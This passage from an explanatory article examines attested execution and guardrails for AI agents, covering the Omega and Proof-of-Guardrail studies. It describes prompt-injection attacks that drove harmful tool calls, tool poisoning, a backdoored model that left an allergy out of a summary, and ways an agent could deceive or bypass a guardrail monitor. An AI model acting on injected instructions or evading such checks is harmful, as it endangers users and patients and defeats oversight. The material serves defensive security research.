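The zeros show that the checks worked when the rules were right. The researchers wrote a rule for each attack, already knowing what it would try to do. A hospital would have to write its rules before seeing the attack, while still allowing every legitimate action its agents might need to take. The last result also depends on the user noticing that a payment of $125 has become $1,125.

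Blocking the harmful action didn't always let the model complete the task. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of requests in normal use and 71.2% under attack. With the rules on, it reached 81% under attack, because it sometimes retried correctly after an error message. A smaller DeepSeek model fell from 76% to 18.3% under attack, and the rules raised that only to 27.3%. The comparison doesn't include results for the rules without an attack, so it doesn't show how often they would interfere with ordinary work.

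Omega was 5% to 20% faster per step than a system that gives each agent its own confidential virtual machine. It was 7% slower than unprotected agents in ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than unprotected agents in containers.

### When a validated model misbehaves

Omega's threat model assumes that once the system has validated a component, it "behaves according to its attested measurement". This can be reasonable for a simple tool like a currency converter, because someone who has read the code knows roughly what it will do, and the measurement confirms that this code is running. A model's measurement confirms only which weights are running, and people can't predict a model's behavior by reading its weights the way they can with simple code.

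The attack tests are good evidence against reading the assumption more broadly. GPT OSS 120B had the same weights, and therefore the same hash, with and without the malicious text. In normal use, it nearly always made the right call. With the text added and no rules to stop it, it made a harmful call about 98% of the time. The measurement is consistent with both behaviours, so the assumption is true but of little use.

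Omega's design allows for some of this. Bodea and colleagues account for attackers who exploit weaknesses in a model's behaviour, and Omega's rules apply whatever the model outputs. The assumption is more worrying where attestation is the only defence. They list model attestation as the protection against backdoors, and tool attestation as the protection against tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the agent. They did not test tool poisoning because they consider Omega immune to it by design.

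Attestation doesn't help if the approved model or tool was already harmful, as with the KX-41 backdoor. No rule about tool calls would have stopped that model either when it sent the correct doctor a summary that omitted the allergy.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

Some guardrails use a second model to judge what the first model has written. Someone using an agent over the internet can't easily tell whether its developer runs the advertised guardrail. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use a TEE to provide evidence that the guardrail is running.

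The TEE first loads and measures a public program that contains the guardrail. The developer's private agent then enters as secret data, and all its inputs, outputs and tool calls have to go through the public program. When the agent answers, the hardware signs the program's measurement together with

d = H(x ‖ r)

where x is the user's request and r is the reply. The user can check that this program produced this reply without learning how the agent works. The developer can still read the conversation, since the design protects the agent's secrets and not the user's.

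The team built a version for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. In simulated attacks, verification caught every change to the guardrail's code, the signed report or the reply. Running the guardrail and producing a reply took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. Signing added about a tenth of a second. The server cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with about one cent for a small ordinary one, or 18.5 times as much.

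In the experiments, the program in the TEE called outside services for all its models, including Llama Guard 3, which judged whether text was safe. The attestation shows that the program sent the text to the named service and used the answer. It doesn't show which weights the service ran, so the provider could still substitute a cheaper model. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust these services. Running the safety model in an attested TEE would close this gap, at extra cost.

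A guardrail can run as promised and still be wrong. On a set of conversations containing toxic content, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. If an agent produced unsafe replies like these, about 46% would get through, each with a valid proof that the guardrail ran. A fact-checking guardrail caught 81% of false claims but also flagged many true ones.

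Jin and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could study the public guardrail and design an agent to deceive it. The agent might also exploit a flaw in the measured program to bypass the guardrail. They suggest accepting only agents made of instructions, with no code of their own, and using guardrails that the research community has tested. They say the method should not be "interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". It is more useful against a developer who would otherwise skip the guardrail to save money than against one who is trying to defeat it.

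### What fixed rules can decide

A fixed rule works when a program can recognise the harm from the action itself, such as an address that isn't on a list, a second purchase, or an output of the wrong size. The rule then works whether the model is mistaken, backdoored or under an attacker's influence. A TEE adds evidence that the rule was in force and that the host didn't remove it.

Many harms depend on what the text means or why someone wants it:

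| Harm | What a fixed rule can do | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sends records to a stranger | Allow only listed recipients | Whether a listed recipient should see these records |
| An agent makes a bad payment | Limit the amount and number of payments | Whether the user owes the money |
| A summary leaves out an allergy | Compare it with the allergy list in the patient's record | Whether the letter mentions an allergy that isn't on the list |
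| A user seeks dangerous instructions | Block exact phrases or limit access | Whether a series of ordinary questions has a harmful purpose |

With better records, fixed rules can replace some judgements. If the hospital keeps allergies in a separate list, a short program can check that the summary mentions each one. The program will miss a new allergy that a specialist describes only in the letter, and it may wrongly flag a summary that uses another name for the same drug.

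A person or another model has to judge the rest. Attestation can identify the model that made the judgement, and an attested test can show how often it was wrong on a known set of letters, but neither can guarantee that the model is right about a particular letter. For something as serious as a penicillin allergy, the hospital would still need a person to compare the summary with the original.
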